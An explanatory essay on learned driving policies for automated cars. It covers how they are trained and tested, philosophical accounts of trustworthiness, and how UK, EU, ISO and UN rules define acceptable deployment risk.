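# Trustworthy learned driving policies, and whether robustness metrics can establish deployment safety

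## What a learned driving policy is and how it is tested

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that maps what the car observes to what it does next. Engineers can write a policy by hand, using rules and formulas that score possible actions. A learned driving policy is a neural network with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using recordings of human driving, trial and error in a simulator, or both. Learned policies now drive robotaxis and power driver-assistance systems on public roads in several countries. Researchers tend to call a policy trustworthy when it scores well in tests, for instance when it finishes nearly every simulated route and keeps doing so while an adversary interferes. Whether such scores can establish that a car is safe enough for public roads depends first on what the tests measure.

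### From sensors to steering

The traditional design splits driving into modules. Perception locates lanes, signals and other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the interest in learned policies to problems at the interfaces between these modules. Engineers may tune a perception module on a detection measure that has little to do with good planning, and a planner may work from a summary that omits information the camera recorded.

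A learned driving policy handles at least planning, the stage just before control. Some policies receive a list of objects and lanes, while others receive raw camera images. A policy can output steering and throttle commands directly, but these are hard to interpret or constrain. Most current research systems instead output a trajectory, which is a short series of future positions. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives camera images, the car's own state and a navigation command, and outputs a series of waypoints, each with a position and a heading. A low-level controller converts the waypoints into control actions, and the car carries out only the first action before the policy plans again. Guan and colleagues point out that trajectories have a practical advantage because another program can check them for collisions or for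 leaving the drivable area before the car follows them.

The policy is therefore smaller than the driving system, which also includes the sensors, any maps, the controller and any component that can overrule the policy. The service that runs the cars includes this system, the people who supervise the cars, and the decisions about where and when they operate. In London, where the British company Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in September 2026, a licensed private hire driver oversees every trip (Leggett, 2026, *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*). If that driver brakes in time, the service has avoided a crash that the policy might have caused. Evidence about a policy, which includes most benchmark scores, therefore does not automatically apply to the whole systems and services that crash records describe, or vice versa.

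### States, actions and return

Researchers usually formalise the driving task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state *s* describes the whole situation at one moment. In Gigapixel, Rowe and colleagues' simulator, it consists of a box for each road user, the lines of the map and the condition of the traffic lights. The action *a* is what the car does, such as steer or brake. The transition function *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each possible next state *s′*, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, earlier history adds nothing to this prediction. The reward *r* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state.

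A real car never observes the full state. A pedestrian behind a parked van is part of the state but doesn't appear in any camera image. Strictly speaking, the task is therefore a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and the policy acts on observations rather than the full state.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that a policy collects in one run:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … = Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ

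In an invented example, a highway run lasts five seconds, with one decision per second and γ = 0.9. The designer awards 1 point for each second at a proper speed, 0 for a second of hard braking, and −10 for a collision, which ends the run.

| Run | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 4.10 |
| Hard braking in the third second | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 4.10 − 0.81 ≈ 3.29 |
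| Collision in the fifth second | 1, 1, 1, 1, −10 | 3.44 − 6.56 ≈ −3.12 |

The ordering depends on the designer's choices, although it looks sensible. With γ = 0.9, a collision thirty seconds ahead adds only −10 × 0.9³⁰, or about −0.42, to the return. With γ = 0.99, it adds about −7.4. Rowe and colleagues compute their reward as a weighted sum of separate terms for factors such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort, and different weights would give the same drive a different return. A return therefore has meaning only relative to a particular reward function and discount, unlike stopping distance, which any two laboratories could measure and compare.

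### How a policy learns

Imitation learning trains a network on demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network receives a recorded situation and is trained to match what the human driver did. PilotNet, the best-known early system of the deep-learning period, learned in this way to steer from a front camera and drove on real roads. At a junction, the same image can call for a left or a right turn, so later designs added the navigation command as an input. A harder problem is drift, in which a small error puts the car somewhere human drivers seldom went. There is little training data for such places, so the next error is larger, and the car may end up off its route or in a collision. Rowe and colleagues argue that collecting more human driving data does not by itself remove this weakness. One remedy is to disturb the recorded paths so that the network has examples of recovery.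 Another is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, in which the learner drives and an expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached. The expert is often a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated world, and Guan and colleagues warn that such an expert can be a poor teacher because it reacts to things that the learner's cameras cannot show.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy acts in a simulator and collects rewards, and training raises the expected return by making actions that led to high returns more likely. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the policy experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. But it needs a vast amount of experience, often billions of simulated steps, and somebody has to write a reward function, which is harder than it looks. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a keynote by the head of Tesla's AI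 team, gave the example of a car that can avoid a large puddle only by entering the oncoming lane. A human who can see that the road is clear can decide easily, but it is awkward to weigh the unpleasantness of the puddle against the risk of the lane in numbers. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has so far been most useful as a supplement to imitation, and industrial practice fits that description fairly well. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists an improved reinforcement learning stage among the changes to its driver-assistance software, and *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes reinforcement learning in simulation alongside training on records from the road.

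Self-play is a kind of closed-loop training in which copies of one policy control all the cars in the simulation. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and dangerous encounters that are rare in recordings of human driving occur often. Rowe and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a small "teacher" on simple lists of objects. They varied the reward weights between simulated cars, which made some drivers cautious and others aggressive. The teacher then supplied the correct trajectories for training a much larger, camera-based "student" that drove every car in the scene. Training the student directly through billions of steps of trial and error would have taken too much computation, even though the simulator, Gigapixel, draws the world as plain boxes and produces 50,000 agent steps per second on one graphics processor. Finally, they adapted only the perception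 part of the student to real camera images. On a photorealistic closed-loop benchmark, the result slightly outscored the best of the comparison planners that had learned from human trajectories. Self-play still leaves a gap between simulated and real traffic, because copies of a policy share habits that human drivers may not have, and varying the reward weights only partly closes it.

End-to-end driving describes how a system is structured, and engineers can combine it with any of these training methods. Guan and colleagues apply the term when training optimises the entire mapping from inputs to driving output for the final driving task. Such a system may still contain intermediate maps or lists of objects. Tesla's version is close to the pure form. Elluswamy described a single large network that takes in video and produces the next steering and acceleration command. He argued that this avoids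 losing information between perception and planning, and showed a car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, behaviour that would be tedious to write as a rule. The objection is that a failure inside such a network is hard to locate. Guan and colleagues add that joint training can reward shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own motion and making little use of the images. Waymo also trains its networks end to end but keeps explicit objects and road elements inside them, partly so that other software can check the result. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo and Tesla are competitors, and each argues in favour of its existing product.

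### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses a recorded drive. The policy receives the recorded sensor data and plans a path, but the plan doesn't control the car. The tester measures how far the planned path lies from the one the human driver took. Such tests are popular because they are cheap and exactly repeatable. However, the recorded path is only one driver's choice on one occasion, so a policy that gives a cyclist more room than the human did gets a worse score.

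An open-loop test also cannot detect drift. Suppose a policy steers a car 20 centimetres too far to the right every second. The test measures each step from the human driver's recorded position, so it shows a small, steady error. In a closed-loop test, where the policy's actions change the situations it meets next, the errors add up, and after five seconds the car is a metre off course and perhaps across the lane marking.

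A compromise between the two lets the policy control the car while the surrounding traffic replays a recording. Guan and colleagues call this non-reactive simulation. Waymo classes it as open-loop testing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video replay, because the other cars do not react to what the newcomer does. For example, a recorded car behind will not brake when the policy brakes. Elluswamy, whose company disagrees with Waymo about nearly everything else in the design, also warned that excellent open-loop results may not carry over to how the car drives. The academic survey reaches the same conclusion, which makes the limits of open-loop scores one of the more settled points in this field.

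Most closed-loop testing happens in simulation. Simulators range from worlds of plain boxes, like Gigapixel, to generative models that produce artificial sensor data. Waymo (2026) introduced one such model, the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements its cars use. Tesla's learned simulator generates the views of eight cameras at once. Tesla's engineers replay an old failure with a newer policy in control, or alter a recorded scene so that a car that had stayed in its lane cuts across the policy's path. Simulation lets engineers repeat rare and dangerous events at will, but the simulated world may differ from the road in ways that matter.

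Simulation also involves chance, which researchers control with random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence of "random" events. In training, seeds affect the network's initial parameters and the actions it tries, among other things, so identical code run with two different seeds produces two different policies. In testing, seeds can affect when traffic appears and how it behaves, so the same policy can have a different drive with each seed. A result from a single seed is only one of a range of possible results. To interpret an average, readers need to know whether the researchers varied the training seeds or the test seeds.

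### Where the car may drive

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Tesla, for example, initially limited its driverless rides in Austin to speeds below 40 miles per hour. Test results are evidence about a domain only to the extent that the tests sampled its conditions. When London licensed Wayve's cars for supervised trips, Siddartha Khastgir cautioned in the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments* against assuming that technology tested elsewhere is ready for the city.

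A driving policy's operating domain can also shrink. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars entered construction zones, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, and the company paused freeway rides in all its markets. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) quotes Waymo describing the pause as temporary. The word "freeway" includes freeways with lanes closed for roadworks, and good average performance in ordinary freeway driving may reveal little about how a policy performs there.

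### Services in late 2026

Waymo runs fully driverless cars in 14 American cities, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Of the three companies discussed here, it has published the clearest account of a separate safety check. In that account, an onboard layer checks every trajectory the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when one fails. Waymo describes this layer as independent but also AI-based, so it is more than a short list of fixed rules. The account doesn't include a figure for how often the layer intervenes.

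Tesla put its purpose-built Cybercab into robotaxi service in Austin on 3 September, and its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without supervision by the end of that month, as 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Tesla's software for private owners, FSD (Supervised), requires an attentive driver. Elluswamy's keynote mentioned no separate component that could overrule the network. He said engineers can prompt the network to output its picture of the scene or explain a decision, and that this gives some assurance of safety. Such outputs help with diagnosis, but they come from the same network that drives the car.

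Wayve (2026) describes its technology as end-to-end AI and its London rides as supervised. A February 2026 funding announcement published by the Canadian pension investor OTPP credits the company with a "safety-by-design architecture", but that phrase does not specify whether a separate component can block the model's plan.

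## What "trustworthy" means for a driving policy

A passenger in a driverless car trusts it, at least for the length of the trip, whether or not it deserves that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Writers on driving policies sometimes conflate the two. For example, fortiss' *Towards developing trustworthy behavior for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning*, a project page from a German research institute, describes the consultancy Deloitte's framework for trustworthy AI as a set of criteria that algorithms must satisfy "to gain human trust". But a smooth ride and a reassuring screen could gain trust without any change to the policy.

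The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to treating trust as a good in itself. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing for the British Academy, argues that societies should want well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, and that simply aiming for more trust is foolish. Bernie Madoff's clients, for example, trusted him for almost two decades while he defrauded them. O'Neill judges trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability. Competence and reliability apply fairly easily to a driving policy, but honesty concerns claims and commitments, so it applies to the company that reports on the policy.

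The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. A person may sensibly trust a policy to drive on dry city streets and distrust it in snow. A claim that a policy is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the operational design domain.

### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, and the dispute over machines depends on what else is required. Annette Baier thought it was goodwill. In her account, a person who breaks our trust betrays us, while an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints us. Hardin thought it was self-interest, so that a trustworthy person looks after another's interests because the relationship is worth keeping. A network that outputs waypoints has neither goodwill nor a relationship to keep.

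Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan allows that AI satisfies "rational" accounts, which treat trust as a prediction that someone will perform, but regards this kind of trust as only reliance. Other accounts require a trustee who has feelings or can be held responsible. In a case Ryan takes from Herman Tavani, a passenger orders a robot chauffeur to run a red light because his wife needs a hospital, and the robot refuses. The passenger may feel let down, but the robot has not betrayed him, because its programming allowed it no other choice. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, made the same objection in 2019. In an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy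 or untrustworthy.

Ryan argues that it would be absurd for a manufacturer to disclaim responsibility for a crash caused by its faulty driving system by saying that the car made its own decision, and that calling the car trustworthy makes this excuse easier. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) repeats the warning about misplaced responsibility. This practical concern is a good reason to use the word "trustworthy" carefully, but it doesn't show that cars lack the property people usually mean by it.

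Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer does not depend on whether the car has a character. In their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it has a strong disposition to meet the obligations that come with its function. A function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of success. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. Where the two conflict, the function that comes from history takes priority. Simion and Kelp therefore conclude that a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours is not trustworthy, even though it works exactly as designed. By the same reasoning, a car whose makers never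 intended it to notice cyclists would not be trustworthy. The account is less helpful on finer points, because driverless cars have a short history and it is unclear what obligations that history has given them beyond carrying people without hitting anything.

Fei Song's reply, *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), argues that trustworthy AI needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions around it. The debate continues in *Beyond the algorithm* (March 2026), which praises Simion and Kelp for separating trustworthiness from reliability without making goodwill essential, but also finds fault with their account. Song's division between the technology and the people around it works well for driving. A policy can be trustworthy in the modest sense that its dispositions are good enough for a stated task, while the people who decide where it drives remain answerable for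 what it does.

### Three uses of the word

In research on robust reinforcement learning, which trains policies to withstand disturbances, "trustworthy" can have a narrow meaning. He, Huang and Lv (2023), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, equate it with "policy robustness and collision safety". This definition is useful because researchers can measure both parts, by disturbing the policy and counting collisions. Other work uses the term more loosely. The abstract of a Berkeley dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Decision Making through Reinforcement Learning*, begins with "safety and trustworthiness" and a few sentences later uses "safety and reliability" in the same role.

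The European Union uses the word far more broadly. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the expert group's framework to cars for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They warn readers not to take "trustworthy" literally, because it is a label for a whole framework. Under that framework, AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and it must meet seven requirements:

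- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- the system is safe and withstands faults and attacks
- it protects personal data
- its makers can trace and explain what it does, and they tell users its limits
- it treats different groups of people fairly
- it serves society and does not harm the environment
- somebody answers for the results

These requirements break down into 70 criteria, of which 22 concern technical robustness and safety. The narrow meaning covers only some of those 22. Other criteria, such as the effect on drivers' jobs, are unrelated to how a policy steers.

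The broad usage matters because it may shape the law. In a later brief, the Joint Research Centre expected future EU rules for autonomous vehicles to align with the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The broad usage has also influenced research. An EU project on automated mobility drew on the 2021 report for its own method, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023). But a list of requirements provides no rule for combining them into an overall judgment, such as whether to trust a car that protects its passengers' data perfectly but brakes too late. Fernández Llorca and Gómez acknowledge that the requirements can conflict and that some depend on immature technology. Simion and Kelp object more fundamentally that such lists give no reason for including one property and leaving out another.

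Assurance engineers, whose job is to show that critical systems merit confidence, call a system trustworthy if a justified argument, backed by evidence, shows that it does what someone claims for it. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) applies the vocabulary of assurance to AI. For a driving policy, the claim might be that a car will stop for school buses in one city during daylight. Engineers often set out the argument as a safety case. Its value depends heavily on the claim, since a company can support a modest claim thoroughly and still have shown too little to justify putting the car on the road.

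### What each property demands

A **safe** policy keeps the risk of harm from its driving at an acceptable level throughout its domain, for people inside and outside the car. A policy with a low average risk can still put one group at high risk. Fernández Llorca and Gómez want the same level of safety for every kind of road user, which may require a policy to drive differently around different people, for example by leaving more room for a child than for an adult who is watching the traffic.

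**Robustness** means that a policy keeps driving acceptably when something disturbs its observations or the car's response. The fortiss project, for example, looked at uncertain observations and random delays. **Generalisation** is the ability to handle situations that were missing from training, and researchers often discuss the two together. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, recommends adversarial training partly because other vehicles, pedestrians and road conditions may differ from those in training. But robustness and generalisation are different abilities, and a policy might cope with badly degraded images of an open freeway yet fail on a sharp image of one closed for roadworks.

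**Rule compliance** requires the policy to obey traffic law and recognise the exceptions, such as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. The policy may also have to disobey a passenger. Tavani's passenger had an excellent reason to want the robot to run a red light, but its refusal protected any driver approaching on the green.

**Predictability** means that other road users can anticipate what the car will do, which depends partly on what they expect of a car. A policy can be perfectly repeatable in the laboratory, always choosing the same action in the same state, and still surprise the driver behind by braking hard at certain shadows. Fernández Llorca and Gómez call for mutual awareness between the vehicle and the people it interacts with, but they also note that pedestrians who know the car will always stop may take advantage of it.

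A policy should also **recognise its limits**, or work with a component that does. When confidence is low or the car is about to leave its domain, the system needs a fallback. The engineering body SAE International defines a "minimal risk condition" as a state, such as standing at the roadside, to which a driver or system brings a car to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be finished. Fernández Llorca and Gómez note that the definition leaves open how much remaining risk is acceptable. This is a serious gap, because stopping in a live freeway lane may be more dangerous than driving slowly to the next exit. It is also hard to recognise when a fallback is needed, because a network can be confident and wrong.

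**Interpretability** lets people find out why a policy acted as it did. Simion and Kelp argue that the need for it varies with the system's function. Someone refused a mortgage needs an explanation to improve their credit score, while a patient may gain little from an explanation of how a complicated diagnostic program works. A passenger is perhaps more like the patient, but engineers and crash investigators need explanations. Fernández Llorca and Gómez add that making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate.

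Trustworthiness also depends on why an agent behaves well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His motive makes him untrustworthy, even though he is reliable. A network has no motives, but its actions depend on particular features of what it observes. If a policy has learned to brake for the painted stripes at crossings rather than for the people, it will seem to yield to pedestrians, but it won't brake for someone who crosses where there are no stripes.

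**Accountability** belongs to the operator and the manufacturer, and training cannot make a policy accountable. It requires records of what happened, independent audits and a way for injured people to get redress. Fernández Llorca and Gómez observe that a victim or insurer who wanted to prove a fault would need much the same expertise as a professional auditor, which would be very expensive. Placing the burden of proof on the manufacturer would help. Ryan's objection is correct on this point, but the policy itself can still be called trustworthy in the modest sense.

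### A car that never moves

A policy that keeps the car parked at the kerb in every state never drives into anyone. Disturbing its observations does not change its output, so any measure of how far an adversary can shift its choices is zero. If trustworthiness meant only robustness and collision avoidance, no policy could be more trustworthy than this one. In practice, researchers avoid this result because their reward functions usually reward progress, so their experiments include a requirement that the definition lacks.

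Katherine Hawley's theory of trustworthiness runs into a similar problem. For Hawley, trustworthy people avoid commitments they will not fulfil, which they can do by making very few. Simion and Kelp reply with the example of a self-driving car that takes on no commitments, so it won't agree to take anyone to City Hall. They judge it less trustworthy than a car that accepts such trips but doesn't always complete them. That seems right if failure means arriving late or at the wrong entrance, but the car that refuses every trip seems more trustworthy if failure means running someone over. The conditions also matter, because a trustworthy car should refuse to set off in thick fog if that is outside its domain.

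### A policy that is reliably dangerous

Suppose a policy in simulation passes every row of parked cars at 50 kilometres per hour with 40 centimetres to spare, even in rain, with camera noise and with every random seed. Its return hardly varies, and it finishes every route without a collision. It avoids collisions because the simulated car doors never open, whereas on a real street someone will eventually open one.

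The policy was reliable throughout. Reliability is the probability that something will do what its specification requires, whereas safety depends on whether the result harms anyone. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson writes that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety" (quoted in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*). The policy with the narrow clearance shows why reliability isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because a car whose lidar often fails may still be safe if it pulls over safely each time. Leveson also insists that safety is a property of the whole system, so the same 40 centimetres might be harmless on a road where nobody can park.

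Safety engineers have argued about how much follows from this. In a mailing-list thread, *Relationship of reliability and safety*, one participant pointed out that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about all possible systems. Leveson's sentence therefore leaves open how much reliability contributes to safety in a particular machine. Unreliable brakes, for example, plainly make a car more dangerous. Consistency in a driving policy is valuable when the consistent behaviour is safe, which testers have to establish separately. An assurance argument that claims only that the policy meets its specification can fail in the same way, since the specification may itself permit the narrow clearance.

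### A safe policy that nobody has reason to believe safe

Suppose two companies run exact copies of a safe policy in identical cars on the same streets. One has years of relevant evidence about the policy, while the other obtained the file last week and knows nothing about it. As a property of the policy, trustworthiness must be the same in both cases, as it is under Simion and Kelp's definition. Under the assurance definition, the policy is trustworthy only in the first company's case, because only that company can produce the argument.

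The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "well-grounded" if its object is trustworthy, and "justified" if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. Trust in the second company's copy would be well-grounded but unjustified. The reverse can happen when a dangerous policy passes careful tests by luck and people trust it on that evidence.

A regulator cannot act on a property that nobody has detected, so a decision about public roads has to rest on evidence, even though the property itself protects people. The second company could not solve its problem by publishing the network's parameters because, as O'Neill argues in her criticism of transparency, publishing material does little for people who cannot understand or assess it. The company would need evidence that bears on a definite claim about where and how the car will drive. Until it had that evidence, an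 honest company would admit that it did not know whether the policy was safe.

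## What a claim of deployment safety asserts

A claim that driverless cars are safe to deploy on public roads has to cover a whole system, a domain, a period of time and a level of risk that somebody has agreed to accept. For example, a company might claim that a certain model of car, running a certain version of the software and backed by a staffed control room, will carry passengers in central Bristol at up to 50 kilometres per hour for the next year without exposing anyone to an unacceptable risk. A benchmark score usually covers only the policy as it was on the day of the test.

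British law includes all four elements. Under Part 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which was not yet in force in June 2026, the Secretary of State judges whether a vehicle can drive itself safely in the places and circumstances in which it will travel, so the same car may pass for one town and fail for another. A designated company must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the test, and the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation if it stops doing so. The Act defines travelling "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", which implies that some risk will remain.

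### Risk and unreasonable risk

Engineering standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pedestrian, for whom the probability of harm depends on how often the car behaves hazardously, how much time it spends near pedestrians, and how often someone averts the collision.

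For example, a car might meet 1,000 crossing pedestrians a day and fail to slow for one in 100,000. If the pedestrian jumps clear in nine out of ten of those failures, the car hits someone about once every 1,000 days. A fleet of 1,000 such cars hits one person a day on average, even though each car slows for 99.999 per cent of the pedestrians it meets. The risk also depends on speed, because a collision at 50 kilometres per hour is far more likely to kill than one at 10.

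Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but they cover different sources of harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering computer that crashes. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are incompletely specified or not capable enough for their domain. If a network overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual costume while the hardware works correctly, the failure falls under ISO 21448, as do most of the failures that researchers look for in learned policies.

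*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) examines how ISO 26262 puts this definition into practice. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in the relevant situation, and by how well the driver or other people can control the event. The ratings determine an "automotive safety integrity level", which determines the precautions they must take. But the standard sets no explicit limit on the remaining risk and doesn't quantify how much risk each precaution removes. Salem and colleagues argue that this was good enough for driver assistance because a human who could overrule the system provided a reference for acceptable risk. A driverless car has no such human, so its developer has to state the acceptable level explicitly, as ISO 21448 requires.

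UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a driver, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. Nolte and colleagues found that neither regulation defines risk, but both define unreasonable risk as an overall risk to the vehicle's occupants and other road users that is higher than it would be with a competent and careful human driving. Unlike the UN regulation, the EU regulation ties the acceptance criteria to the operational design domain. That link matters because a careful driver's risk on a motorway is a poor standard for a car that operates near schools. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, and Salem and colleagues note that there is no common understanding of which criteria are valid.

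Some laws appear to demand no risk at all. The German regulation on autonomous vehicles requires authorities to revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Nolte and colleagues point out that such wording, taken literally, would prohibit the vehicles altogether. The same regulation also compares the car's risk with the usual risk of local traffic in one passage, and requires more safety than human drivers provide in another. Since any car in traffic carries some risk, a company could only show that it meets the relative standards.

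### How safe is safe enough

One possible standard is that a driverless car should be safer than the average human driver. This is a modest demand because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats a "careful and competent" driver as a higher standard for this reason. In a hypothetical city, average drivers are involved in 10 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres, and careful and competent drivers in 6. A driverless fleet with a rate of 8 would meet the first standard but not the second.

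The 2024 Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers. The government's draft principles, published in June 2026, aim only to equal that level. When an earlier government consulted on this standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Several respondents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

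The phrase is hard to turn into a test because there is no agreed crash rate for a careful and competent driver. Participants in government workshops tended to describe such a driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely by statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers who are good enough to begin training as driving examiners. The British draft also relies on behaviours that testers can check, and the government expects cars that show these behaviours to be as safe overall as careful and competent drivers. A driving test supports that kind of inference fairly well for human learners, because they have ordinary eyesight and common sense. A network might drive faultlessly in the test and still fail to recognise something that no human would miss. The consultation acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, but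 it does not explain how a test of human-like behaviours would find them.

Positive risk balance requires that fewer people come to harm across the whole road network with the cars than without them. The Act has a similar second aim, that road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would otherwise have been. A fleet could drive as safely as a careful human and still miss this target. For example, the fleet in the invented city might improve its rate to 6 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres and drive that distance in a year. If 40 million of those kilometres replace trips by average drivers that would have led to 4 serious injuries, and the other 60 million replace journeys on an underground railway that injured practically nobody, the city has 6 serious injuries instead of 4. The government expects careful cars to improve road safety overall, but whether they do depends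 partly on which journeys they replace.

Total harm can also fall while one group becomes worse off. If serious injuries in a city drop from 100 to 80 a year, but injuries to pedestrians rise from 20 to 30, the risk balance is positive. But pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the service, face 50% more risk. Under the draft British principles, developers should avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" leaves open how large an increase the government would tolerate.

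### Crash totals and the cost of delay

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, argue that a favourable crash total is not enough to establish safety. Their 2024 paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, reviews the automotive standards and collects safety problems that the technical definitions fail to cover, according to Nolte and colleagues. It proposes a definition of risk that includes harm to society and how much a loss matters to the people affected, as well as net physical or monetary harm.

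A robotaxi fleet can halve a city's crashes and still be unsafe if it repeatedly blocks fire engines or drives past school buses while children are getting off. The police would not let a human driver keep passing those buses just because he had not yet hit anyone or had a better crash record than average.

Nolte and colleagues agree that definitions limited to physical harm can be too narrow, but they think existing definitions of risk allow for a broader idea of harm. They would count violations of things people value, such as mobility and legality, as harm, and they criticise Koopman and Widen for adding "loss" as a separate term. The disagreement is largely about vocabulary. On either view, a company needs evidence about particular patterns of behaviour as well as an overall crash rate.

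The main reply to demands for stricter standards is that delay leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures, and in nearly all of them, allowing cars that were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting for cars that were 75 or 90 per cent safer. For example, if the driving that automated cars could take over killed 1,000 people a year, cars that were 10 per cent safer would save 100 lives a year, and waiting ten years for something better would mean 1,000 more deaths. *Automated vehicles* similarly warns that a standard above "careful and competent" would probably delay deployment and the safety benefits that the government expects from it.

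The argument from delay depends on knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer. If they are 10 per cent more dangerous, early deployment would cause 100 extra deaths a year, and it takes a great deal of driving to tell the two cases apart. The argument also does not justify leaving a known fault in place. A company whose cars fail to stop for school buses can keep the cars away from schools when the buses are running while it fixes the problem, without taking the whole fleet off the road.

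### What regulators ask for in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) listed Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. The forum adopted two texts: UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the official approval of vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries such as the United States may take into their own law. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, whereas the British consultation had expected early 2027. The dates may refer to different texts.

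The central principle of the draft UNECE regulation is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). To show this, a manufacturer must submit a safety case and operate an audited system for managing safety from development to retirement. It must also demonstrate that its simulators and other test methods are credible, equip its vehicles to record safety data, and report on how they perform in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the omission was deliberate. One of the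 drafting group's chairs explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

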